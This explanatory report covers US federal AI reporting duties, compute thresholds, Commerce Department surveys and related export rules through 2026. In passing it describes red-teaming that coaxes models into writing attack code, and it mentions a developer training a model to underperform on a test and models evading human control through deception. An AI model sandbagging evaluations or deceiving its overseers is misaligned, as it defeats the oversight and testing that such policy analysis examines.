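# Effects of US Federal Reporting Requirements and Compute Thresholds on AI Development and Safety Practice

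## What the federal government has asked of AI developers since 2023

The United States has no general statute on artificial intelligence. Since July 2023, two administrations have tried to learn about the most powerful AI models and influence how companies build them through executive orders, agency guidance, testing agreements, and promises that company leaders made at the White House. Only one of these measures, President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023, put a general duty on developers to report to the government. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, and the reviews and audits his administration has arranged since then are voluntary.

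It is much harder to tell whether these federal measures made AI safer than whether companies complied with them, mostly because nobody can observe what the companies would have done otherwise.

### Terms

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, a computer repeatedly runs data through the model, measures the error and slightly adjusts the weights. The total number of arithmetic operations this takes is the model's *training compute*. Engineers count it in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. Each operation is a single calculation, such as a multiplication, on numbers stored in a kind of scientific notation.

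A *compute threshold* is a level of computing work or speed above which a legal duty applies. The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) set one threshold for models at 10²⁶ operations and another for computing clusters at 10²⁰ operations per second. FLOP measure an amount of work, while FLOP per second measure a machine's speed, much as kilometres measure distance and kilometres per hour measure speed. A cluster exactly at its threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach the model threshold. Real training uses only part of the chips' maximum speed, so several weeks is more realistic.

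A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a model can lose that status when rivals overtake it. Regulation requires a firmer category, and the Biden and Trump administrations chose different ones. Biden's order applied to "dual-use foundation models", meaning models with at least tens of billions of parameters, trained on broad data and usable in many contexts, that perform well (or could easily be modified to perform well) at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. One of the order's examples is helping non-experts make biological weapons. Models that met these criteria were covered even if they had safeguards to refuse dangerous requests. The Trump administration uses "covered frontier models", a category that depends on cyber capabilities. Trump's June 2026 order does not define the term, as the Congressional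 Research Service pointed out in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and leaves the definition to agencies.

Biden's order defines *red-teaming* as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". For example, a virologist might spend days trying to get a model to produce a dangerous laboratory protocol, while a colleague uses a script to send it thousands of disguised requests for malicious code. A *developer* is the company that trains the model, as distinct from the firms that build products on it.

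### From the 2023 commitments to December 2026

On 21 July 2023 the Biden White House announced that seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had promised, among other things, to have insiders and outsiders test their models before release and to share what they learned about risks. Eight more companies joined them that September. No agency was responsible for checking whether the companies did what they had promised.

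President Biden issued Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies and can bind private companies only through powers that Congress has already granted. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on supplying the national defence, and gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from the developers of the largest models. He also gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce agency that issues voluntary technical guidance, 270 days to write guidelines on safe development and red-teaming. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI separately agreed to let NIST examine their major new models before and after release.

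In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs industrial surveys and export controls, proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. The proposal was a draft for public comment with no binding force, and BIS never issued a final version. Trump revoked the underlying executive order on his first day back in office, which he could do without Congress because a president can revoke a predecessor's executive orders.

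Executive Order 14409, issued on 2 June 2026, was the next presidential measure to deal directly with access to frontier models. Under the order, developers may let the government examine models with advanced cyber capabilities for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The order rules out compulsory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. On 4 August, officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House to clear up confusion about how the government would treat frontier models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government had not published the resulting rules.

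Six companies then signed an accord with Trump on 29 September 2026. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described it as a four-point plan based on independent audits and internal controls, and as a continuation of self-regulation. On 3 December the signatories agreed on dates, including 31 December 2026 for hiring an external auditor and 31 January 2027 for minimum internal standards, according to the White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

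Changing names can make federal documents confusing to read. On the day of the accord, Trump also ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The order, which the Hindustan Times printed in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the new term the existing legal meaning of the old one. The federal AI testing centre inside NIST was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, then CAISI, and has been called CAISSI since 2026. Trump also announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October. Its members have 120 days to recommend what role the government should play, and they are expected to look at how companies report AI-related breaches and hacks, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026).

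### No federal statute requires reports

As of early December 2026, no federal statute requires frontier developers to report on their models. In a late-November survey for the law firm Baker McKenzie, *United States*, Tam found several bipartisan proposals for mandatory audits, incident reports and evaluations before release, none of which had become law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. The annual defence bill often carries unrelated provisions through Congress at the end of the year, but it seemed unlikely to include a reporting requirement. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, described a push to attach AI provisions to the bill, but the provisions they listed concern exports of AI chips.

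The pending bills would go much further than Biden's order did. Representative Jay Obernolte's FRONTIER Act, introduced in June 2026, would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. It would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend work on a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan has since revised that bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revision with two newer proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and a draft called the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies. Most of the SAFE draft would take effect 18 months after passage, which would be mid-2028 even if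 it passed in January 2027.

Expecting passage by then seems optimistic. Bills that have not become law lapse when the current Congress ends in January, and their sponsors must reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, with Trump still in the White House. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that lawmakers are still divided on which ideas should go into a final bill and on whether federal rules should override state ones.

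Some states have acted ahead of the federal government. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to report critical incidents and to publish safety frameworks, which are their own rules on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them. New York's law takes effect in January 2027. A frontier developer in the United States may therefore well be legally required to report to a state rather than to the federal government.

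### Duties, thresholds and guidance

People often run together three things that Biden's order combined.

A duty to report requires a company to hand over information but does not restrict what the company trains or releases. It may not even require the company to produce that information. Until NIST had written its red-teaming guidance, Biden's order called for the results of any tests a developer had run for certain dangers, so a developer that ran no such tests had no results to send.

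A threshold determines who falls under a duty, and it can be badly placed even when the duty is sensible. It does not have to be based on compute. Biden's order used training compute as a proxy for dangerous capability because a company can estimate compute before training starts. Trump's 2026 order directs agencies to measure cyber capability itself, using classified tests.

Guidance describes good practice for developers, who are not required to follow it. Here, guidance also includes the voluntary commitments, the voluntary reviews and the accord, since a company can decline all of them without breaking a law.

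| Measure | Duty to report | Threshold | Guidance or request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments, July 2023 | None | None; companies chose to sign | Testing before release, sharing of risk information |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 to January 2025 | Yes, to the Commerce Department | 10²⁶ operations; 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data; 10²⁰ operations per second for clusters | NIST guidelines |
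| BIS proposal, September 2024 | Quarterly, had it become final | Compute, had it become final | None |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | None | Cyber capability, by classified tests | Government review of up to 30 days |
| Accord, September 2026 | None | None; six companies signed | External audits, internal controls |

The 30-day review is legally voluntary, but a company that may soon need the government's goodwill probably does not regard it as entirely optional. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Trump administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, using powers separate from the June order. Hashim and colleagues argue that the MONITOR Act's licensing would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

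### Four links between a measure and safety

For a federal measure to make AI safer in the way its designers usually have in mind, four things have to be true:

1. It covers the right models, meaning the ones that could do serious harm.
2. It gives officials information they lacked.
3. It changes what developers do.
4. The change reduces harm.

Suppose a hypothetical developer, Larkfield, trains a model in the spring of 2024, while Biden's executive order is in force. Its cluster has a theoretical maximum of 5 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, half the level at which the cluster itself would have to be reported. Larkfield gets 40% of that in practice, or 2 × 10¹⁹, so the run crosses the reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations on its 58th day and ends on day 70 with a total of about 1.2 × 10²⁶. Larkfield reports to the Commerce Department what it is training, how it protects the weights, and that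 its red team got the model to write working attacks on a widely used piece of software.

The threshold caught a model worth knowing about. Suppose a rival, Osier, used 6 × 10²⁵ operations and much better data, and its model writes better attacks than Larkfield's. Osier files nothing because its training run is below the threshold. The first link therefore holds for Larkfield but not for Osier.

The Commerce Department learns little from the report if Larkfield had already published the red team's finding. If Larkfield had kept it private, officials learn something new, provided someone in the department has the time and training to understand it.

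Biden's order gave those officials no power to block a release, so any change in Larkfield's conduct has to come from persuasion or from its managers' discomfort at reporting such a result to the government in writing. Suppose the managers delay the release by three weeks and train the model to refuse requests for attack code. (They could also have reacted less helpfully, by stopping the run on day 57 or not running the awkward test.) Larkfield will have behaved better, but just as many systems will be broken into if attackers find a way around the refusals or move to Osier's model.

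If each of the chain's four links held three-quarters of the time, independently of the others, all four would hold a little under a third of the time. But safety can also improve in other ways. Officials who read Larkfield's report could warn the software's maker, who could repair the flaw whatever Larkfield did with its model. Guidance can skip the second link, since a developer may adopt a NIST test without telling the federal government.

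### Why a change after a rule need not come from the rule

Even if the report, the delay, the refusals, and the drop in break-ins all happened, the order might deserve no credit. Larkfield's managers may have planned the delay before they filed, or a bank that wanted to buy the model may have insisted on it. Judging the order's effect requires knowing the *counterfactual*, what Larkfield would have done without the order, and no record of what Larkfield did can settle that.

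The timing of events makes it harder to isolate the effect of Biden's order on testing. Three months before he signed it, seven leading companies promised to test their models, so an increase in red-teaming between 2022 and 2024 could be due to the promise or the order. Models also became more capable over that period, which gives developers a reason to test even without government involvement. Since January 2026, California's law has been another possible cause.

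Officials also tend to base rules on what the better companies already do. Compliance is then excellent from the first day, even though the rule has not yet changed anything. The rule may matter later, if it stops a company under commercial pressure from dropping the practice. Comparing the months just before and just after a rule takes effect can also underestimate its impact, because developers who see the rule coming may adjust earlier.

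The revocation of January 2025 is useful for judging the order's effect because it ended the federal duty in a single day. Developers who had been testing and disclosing only because of the order then had reason to stop. If developers carried on, the order may have been unnecessary, they may have kept a habit it had created, or they may have expected another rule before long. The political climate changed on the same day, so even a sudden stop would be hard to attribute to the end of the duty alone.

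## How training-compute thresholds work and which models they caught

While President Biden's order was in force, a developer had to calculate its training compute to know whether it was required to report to the Commerce Department. The calculation fits on one line, but people can disagree about what to include in it, and a model's total is only loosely related to how much harm the model could do.

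### Counting the operations

Engineers usually estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips, each chip's peak operations per second, the fraction of that speed actually achieved (the *utilisation*) and the length of the run in seconds. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, do this for a single Nvidia A100, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At full speed for a week, it performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations, so a developer would need more than half a million A100s to reach 10²⁶ in that time.

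Nvidia's next chip, the H100, is about three times as fast, with a peak of roughly 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 H100s for 90 days at 35% utilisation:

100,000 chips × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second × 0.35 × 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is 2.7 times Biden's threshold for models, and the run passes the threshold on its 34th day.

Utilisation is the least certain of the four numbers. Chips sit idle while they wait for data from other chips, some of them break, and engineers stop the run to fix problems. At 50% utilisation, the same hardware would do 3.8 × 10²⁶ operations in the same 90 days. The developer can read the true figure from its logs, but an outsider who knows only the size of the cluster has to guess it, and usually the length of the run too.

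A developer can also estimate the total from the model's design before training begins. For the usual kind of language model, it is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and calculating how to correct the parameters takes about four more. Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, could reach its 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations by training a model with a trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. Heim and Koessler recommend a method of this kind and point out that companies already make such estimates to plan their spending.

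Even here, the result depends on how a company counts operations. Training consists mostly of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), the draft rule BIS published in the Federal Register in September 2024, proposed counting that as two operations. Biden's order had not specified how to count it. A company that counted it as one operation would have put Larkfield's run at 6 × 10²⁵ and would not have filed a report.

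Heim and Koessler think the exact method of counting compute is not critical, because the largest runs grow about fourfold a year, so a twofold error amounts to only six months of growth. That reasoning is fair for a regulator choosing a threshold, but the method matters more to a company whose run falls below the 10²⁶ threshold by one method, at 9 × 10²⁵, and above it by another, at 1.1 × 10²⁶.

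### What belongs in the count

Developers train a model in stages. *Pre-training* is the long run in which the model learns from trillions of words. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller, selected dataset. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts tasks and the developer's software adjusts it to make successful behavior more likely.

BIS's draft would have counted compute from every stage of training. It defined training as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power", and named fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback as examples. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They argue that the research linking compute to performance measures pre-training, and that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the total. The largest addition they knew of was 14%, excluding one small robotics model. Other companies also fine-tune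 the same model repeatedly, so a rule that counted every round would require them all to measure and report again.

A small addition to a model's training compute can greatly change what it can do, so two models with nearly identical totals may have very different capabilities. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Their 1% figure also dates from 2024, and developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning.

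Biden's order covered any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, while BIS proposed to cover any training run above that figure. BIS's draft did not make clear whether separate runs for the same model would be counted together. If a company pre-trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and later uses 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, the model is over the threshold, but neither run is unless officials treat the two as one.

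Developers increasingly train models on synthetic data, meaning text that another model wrote, and producing that text takes computing. The EU's AI Act includes that computing in the total, but neither Biden's order nor BIS's draft mentioned it.

Under BIS's wording, a company that abandoned a run after 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations would still have conducted a reportable run. Ten failed attempts at 2 × 10²⁵ operations each would not have counted, even if the lessons from them made the eleventh succeed. Developers use a lot of computing in this way. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, assume that 60% of AI computing in 2025 and 2026 goes to something other than training models for release, mainly research experiments and running finished models for users.

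### The thresholds in Biden's order

Biden's order set interim thresholds of 10²⁶ operations for models, 10²³ for biological models and 10²⁰ operations per second for clusters. He told the Commerce Secretary to define the technical conditions and update them regularly, and the interim thresholds were to apply until the Secretary had defined them. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed keeping the same numbers.

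The number of chips needed to reach the cluster threshold depends on the precision of the arithmetic, which Biden's order did not specify. An H100 can do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, because shorter numbers take less work. A company would therefore have reached the threshold with about 101,000 H100s rated at 16 bits, or about 50,500 rated at 8 bits. The cluster in the example above, with 100,000 H100s, would have been 1% below the threshold at 16 bits and almost twice the threshold at 8 bits.

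Chip makers also advertise a higher speed that assumes the hardware can skip multiplications by zero, a technique called *sparsity*. Using Nvidia's advertised 8-bit figure with sparsity, about 25,000 H100s would have been enough to reach the threshold. BIS ruled out that reading in its draft by specifying performance "without sparsity". It also dropped the order's condition that the machines be in a single data centre, and raised the required speed of the network between them from 100 to 300 gigabits per second.

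A cluster right at the threshold could train a reportable model in about 12 days at full speed, or about 33 days at 35% utilisation. This is presumably why the order required companies to report such clusters, including their locations and computing power, whatever their use.

The biological threshold, for models trained mainly on data such as viral genomes or protein sequences, is 10²³ operations, a thousand times lower than the general one. A thousand H100s at 35% utilisation would cross it in just over three days. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10²⁶ operations cost about $70 million, so 10²³ would cost about $70,000, which a university laboratory could afford. Biden did not explain the number in the order. These models are much smaller than language models, and officials presumably worried that even a modest one might help someone design a dangerous pathogen. But the argument that compute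 thresholds spare small organisations does not apply at this level, and the evidence that compute tracks ability comes mostly from language models.

It was unclear whether biological models met the order's main definition, because a "dual-use foundation model" had to be trained on broad data and protein sequences are a narrow kind of data. BIS left these models out of its quarterly reporting rule and planned a separate survey for them.

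### Why the government chose compute

A company can estimate training compute before training starts, so a regulator can learn about a potentially dangerous model before there is anything to test.

Heim and Koessler base much of their case on this. They add that a cloud company can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the model or its data, and that it is hard to make compute use look lower than it was. A developer could train its model to do badly on a particular test, but with given algorithms it cannot use much less compute without getting a weaker model. Start-ups and universities are unlikely to cross the threshold by accident, because 10²⁶ operations would cost $70 million. That estimate assumes high utilisation and a rental price of $1.80 an hour for an H100, and Heim and Koessler call the price rather optimistic. At the 35% utilisation in the example above, the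 same price gives about $144 million.

Their argument that compute can help a regulator estimate risk has three steps, and they concede that each is loose. First, more compute lowers a model's *loss*, the measure of its errors in training, fairly predictably, and researchers describe this relationship with *scaling laws*. Second, models with lower loss tend to be better at useful tasks, although some abilities seem to jump suddenly and performance on a few tasks has gotten worse as loss fell. Third, more capable models can do more damage, but the amount also depends on who wants to misuse them and how well the potential victims can defend themselves.

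They conclude that compute is "a very crude proxy" for risk, and that regulators should use it only as a first filter. Crossing the threshold should bring duties such as notifying the government and testing for dangerous capabilities, and the test results should determine which expensive safeguards the model needs. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) propose the same division of roles in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. They would ideally limit the estimated risk itself, as American aviation regulators do by requiring that catastrophic failures happen less than once in a billion flight hours, but they think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable. The two papers share an author and come from the same research institute, the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent researchers would be.

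Other fields commonly use first filters of this sort. Heim and Koessler cite the EU's Digital Services Act, which places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users, and US environmental assessments, in which officials check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before they study the site in detail.

By this standard, Biden's order used the threshold sensibly. Since it required nothing beyond reports, a false alarm meant only extra paperwork for a company. A miss was more serious because officials could not go on to test the capabilities of a model they had never heard of.

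### Objections and replies

In a much-cited 2024 critique of compute thresholds, machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker called the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026) and concluded that fixed thresholds would probably fail to reduce risk. The expert group that California's governor convened to advise on AI law also warned against relying on compute alone.

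Compute thresholds are hard to set partly because developers keep finding ways to get the same capabilities from less computing, while computing itself gets cheaper. *Certified Safe* (2024) estimated that training a model with the capabilities then typical of 10²⁶ operations cost over $150 million, and projected that this would fall to $1 million by 2028. As costs fall, a regulator would want to lower the threshold to keep catching models with those capabilities, but also to raise it to avoid being overwhelmed by reports from hundreds of small companies.

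Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a method called *distillation*. The small model gains much of the larger one's ability with far less compute, and may stay under the threshold.

The growth of computing done after training poses the greatest difficulty for the thresholds. Running a finished model is called *inference*, and a developer can use more of it to get better answers, either by letting the model work through a problem in a long chain of intermediate steps or by having it produce a hundred answers and picking the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) estimates that a capability which takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in a model that uses more inference. The figure is illustrative, and the passage gives no experiment to support it, but it is right that more inference can reduce the training needed.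 The paper also compares existing threshold regimes and finds that none imposes a duty based on inference. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a reported figure that developers use about four operations on inference for every one on training.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) treats inference as a serious threat to training-compute thresholds, but it also notes that many ways of using more inference compute reach a plateau, after which further computing adds nothing. With these methods, longer thinking time can only partly make up for a model's small size. The paper suggests keeping the 10²⁶ threshold for pre-training and adding a lower one, perhaps 10²⁴, for models trained to make good use of long inference.

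That proposal would probably cover the right models in 2026, but it would also cover a great many others. Training with 10²⁴ operations costs about $700,000 at Heim and Koessler's rate, and the extra condition would exclude few leading models, since most now reason at length before they answer. The government would have to give up some of the threshold's appeal, which was that only a handful of rich companies had to think about it.

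On the point about efficiency, Heim and Koessler argue that the link between compute and risk will weaken gradually, giving regulators time to adjust the number or add other measures. They seem right about the technology but too hopeful that the government will use that time. Biden's order told the Commerce Secretary to update the thresholds regularly, but in the fifteen months before Trump revoked the order, the department got no further than proposing the original figures again. That record makes Hooker's objection to fixed thresholds harder to dismiss.

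### Which models passed 10²⁶

When Biden signed the order, no known model had reached its threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The largest run of 2023 in Kumar and Manning's data, Google's Gemini Ultra, used about 5 × 10²⁵, about half the threshold. With runs growing fourfold a year, a model should have crossed it around the middle of 2024.

No publicly released model seems to have crossed the 10²⁶ threshold before 2025. In September 2024, BIS wrote in the Federal Register that the threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use", and that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the model and cluster thresholds combined. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), published that February, still reported no known model above 10²⁶. In late April, Kumar and Manning cited two publicly available models above 10²⁶ and about 30 above 10²⁵, the EU's threshold. The two were most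 likely xAI's Grok 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, both released in February 2025, a few weeks after Trump revoked the order.

These counts come largely from Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates training compute from what companies disclose about their chips, data and model sizes. Epoch grades its estimates by confidence, and even those in its best grade can be off by about a factor of three. A model it puts at 2 × 10²⁶ may have taken between 7 × 10²⁵ and 6 × 10²⁶, so outsiders often cannot tell whether a model near the threshold exceeded it.

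Probably no company had released a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations by 20 January 2025, but this does not imply that the reporting duty applied to nobody.

The duty covered companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" such models, and they had to describe training under way or planned. Companies need months to plan, train and test a model of this size, so if Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 were above the threshold, xAI and OpenAI were almost certainly doing reportable work while the order was in force. BIS clearly thought some companies were doing reportable work, because on 26 January 2024 it sent a mandatory survey to those it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. Its draft rule would also have required companies to report runs planned for the following six months.

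The other two thresholds, for computing clusters and biological models, applied separately, so a company could owe a report on a large cluster before it had trained anything there. At least one American company publicly disclosed passing the biological threshold. EvolutionaryScale announced ESM3, a model for designing proteins, in June 2024 and put its training compute at about 10²⁴ operations, ten times the threshold.

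| Date | Models known to be above 10²⁶ | Where the count comes from |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | None or almost none in use | BIS |
| February 2025 | None known | *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* |
| April 2025 | 2 publicly available | Kumar and Manning, citing Epoch AI |
| End of 2028 (forecast) | 45 to 148, median 81 | Kumar and Manning |

Kumar and Manning's forecast starts with the world's total AI compute, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. That rate combines two estimates, 3.4-fold and 6.3-fold, using weights they call subjective. They assume that 40% of the total goes to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divide this training compute among large and small models in the proportions they found in data on 296 models from 2017 to 2023, and count how many models exceed each threshold.

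Their range could overstate or understate how many reports a government would receive. The database includes only notable models, so it misses some, but an American rule would not cover models that foreign companies train and offer only abroad. Still, the forecast implies that the 10²⁶ threshold would have gone from catching a couple of models to dozens within four years.

Kumar and Manning also tried a threshold that covers every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run so far. Their median forecast is then steady, at 14 to 16 models a year. This would suit an agency with a fixed number of staff, but a model would drop out of the category once another run used more than ten times its compute, despite being just as dangerous as before.

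### Compute thresholds in investment and export rules

The federal government also used compute thresholds to control foreign access to American technology. Biden's order told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who rented their machines for very large training runs. The provisional threshold was 10²⁶ operations on a cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second. Rules on American investment in foreign AI companies also use training-compute thresholds, according to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*.

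In January 2025, the Biden administration issued an export control called the AI Diffusion Rule, formally BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. It sorted countries into tiers, limited how many advanced chips companies could send to many of them, and restricted the export of model weights for the first time. The restriction on weights applied to certain advanced models whose developers kept the weights private, with a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations.

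The export-licence requirement attached a much heavier duty to the compute threshold than Biden's 2023 order did. A developer above the threshold would have needed a licence to move its model's weights to some countries, for instance to run the model in a data centre there. Heim and Koessler had argued that a crude measure should trigger only light and provisional duties, and a licence requirement is neither light nor provisional.

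The restriction on weights never took effect. BIS announced on 13 May, two days before the rule was due to start, that it would not enforce it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. BIS did not formally repeal the rule until 19 November 2026, as its *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls* confirms. Companies may have prepared for the rule in early 2025, but no developer had to apply for a licence under it.

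The replacement rule applies its threshold to data centres. A company needs a licence to supply advanced American chips to any data centre in the world that it knows will provide more than 12 million units of *total processing performance* to companies headquartered in, or with an ultimate parent in, China, Macau or certain other countries. The National Law Review (2026) describes the rule as an attempt to stop these companies from using foreign data centres to rent the computing power that export controls keep them from buying.

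Total processing performance, or TPP, is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800 at either 16-bit or 8-bit precision because halving the bits doubles the speed, so TPP avoids the ambiguity in Biden's cluster threshold. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end chips. The new threshold of 12 million TPP is therefore about 760 of them.

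That is very low compared with the figures in Biden's order. At 35% utilisation, 760 H100s would take about 12 years to do 10²⁶ operations, but less than five days to do 10²³. BIS has evidently stopped trying to single out frontier training runs here. The new threshold is low enough to cover a Chinese company that rents chips to run models for its users or to fine-tune a model that someone else trained, uses that Biden's 10²⁶ threshold would have missed.

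Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains how BIS tried to prevent evasion. Data centres that pool their computing over a network count as one, so a supplier cannot split the capacity between buildings. If a foreign data centre will not explain how it checks its customers, BIS will presume the supplier knew of the forbidden use. The licence requirement also covers data centres whose non-Chinese customers are training models for Chinese companies. Services that only recommend products or content are exempt once someone has filed a report about them. Data centres that were already providing this much computing to such companies have 90 days from the rule's effective date, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

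The rule also creates a new federal reporting duty that affects American AI companies. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, with an exception for end users headquartered in the United States. Using the exception requires a monthly report to BIS listing the companies involved, the type and number of chips, and their total processing performance. The report need not include what the American company will train on the chips.

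## Reports to the Commerce Department under the Defense Production Act

In section 4.2(a) of Executive Order 14110, President Biden gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or showed that they intended to develop, models above the compute threshold, and from anyone who acquired, built or owned a cluster above it. No company had to report anything until the Commerce Department acted.

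The owner of a computing cluster had to report only its existence, location and computing power. A model developer had to report much more, and to do so "on an ongoing basis", in the Biden administration's words. It had to describe the training it was doing or planning, and the physical and digital protections against outsiders tampering with it. It had to say who owned and held the model's weights and how it protected them, because anyone who copies the weights has the model without paying to train it. It also had to report its red-teaming results and what it had done in response, such as training the model to refuse certain requests.

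The red-teaming results were supposed to follow guidance from NIST, which NIST had not yet written. Until it did, developers had to report the results of any tests they had run for four dangers: helping people outside governments get biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. The list left out help with chemical and nuclear weapons and evading human control through deception, both of which are in the order's definition of a dangerous model. A developer that found its model could help someone make a nerve agent had no clear duty to report it until NIST issued its guidance.

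### The survey of January 2024

BIS sent out its mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline. The same day, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said at Stanford University's Hoover Institution that companies would have to share their safety data and tell the government every time they trained a new large language model.

A single survey could not achieve that, since it records only what a company is doing or planning when it replies. In the Federal Register (2024), BIS described one round of questions and proposed that companies report any "additions, updates, or changes" since then, which suggests that it had not been collecting updates. If so, the continuing duty Biden intended never really began. Grok 3 and GPT-4.5, probably the first two models to pass 10²⁶ operations, came out a year after the survey, and their developers probably did most of the training after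 replying to it.

BIS's notice confirms that some companies completed the survey. It does not give the questions, how many companies received the survey, how many replied, or anything about the answers. No other official source seems to provide these details.

BIS could not lawfully have published the companies' answers, because Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, the provision it used, forbids disclosing confidential business information from these surveys unless the President determines that withholding it would harm the national defence. The law still allows a summary. BIS surveyed American companies about older types of chips in early 2024 and published a report on the results that December. But perhaps a dozen companies answered the AI survey, so few that even a total could reveal what one of them was doing.

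### The quarterly rule that BIS proposed

In September 2024 BIS proposed to replace the one-off survey with regular reporting. The draft rule applied to American companies and their foreign branches, to American citizens and permanent residents, and to anyone located in the United States. "Company" could include universities and research centres.

On the 15th of January, April, July and October, a covered company would have emailed BIS to say whether it was carrying out a training run or acquiring a cluster above the thresholds, or planned to within six months. The notice could be short because BIS would follow up with questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to resubmit incomplete answers and seven days to answer any further questions. A company that gave notice on 15 April and used all the time allowed would finish on 5 June, or later, depending on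 how long BIS took to read and reply.

If the rule had become final and Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, had decided on 16 April to start its 70-day run on 1 May, the run would have ended on 9 July, six days before Larkfield's next notice was due. BIS would probably have received its first detailed answers in August. This would rarely happen, because a company needs months to prepare a run of that size and would normally have had to declare it in January or April. The six-month horizon suited companies that plan ahead and declare their plans honestly.

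After its last reportable activity, a company would have had to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing to report. This would have let BIS easily monitor companies that might start again.

BIS also widened the content of the reports. Biden's order lists three kinds of information that developers must report, but BIS said in the Federal Register that the order also required a fourth, "other information pertaining to the safety and reliability" of the models or to national security risks. BIS's questions could also go beyond these four. The red-teaming item no longer referred to NIST's guidance, so developers would have had to report the results of any "relevant" testing.

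BIS estimated that the reporting would take 5,000 hours a year for all new respondents combined. With 15 companies, the top of BIS's range, each would spend about 333 hours, or roughly eight weeks of one employee's time. Even at $300 an hour, the total would be $1.5 million a year, about 1% of the $144 million cost of a single training run at the threshold, assuming 35% utilisation.

### Comments for and against

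BIS took public comments until 11 October 2024. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit whose 2023 open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful models, asked BIS to set up a channel through which employees of the covered companies could report concerns. Under the draft, an employee who knew that a report left out an alarming test result would have had no obvious official to tell. The draft relied entirely on what each company chose to tell BIS. The Defense Production Act also lets the government inspect records and take sworn testimony, but BIS did not explain in the draft how it would check companies' answers.

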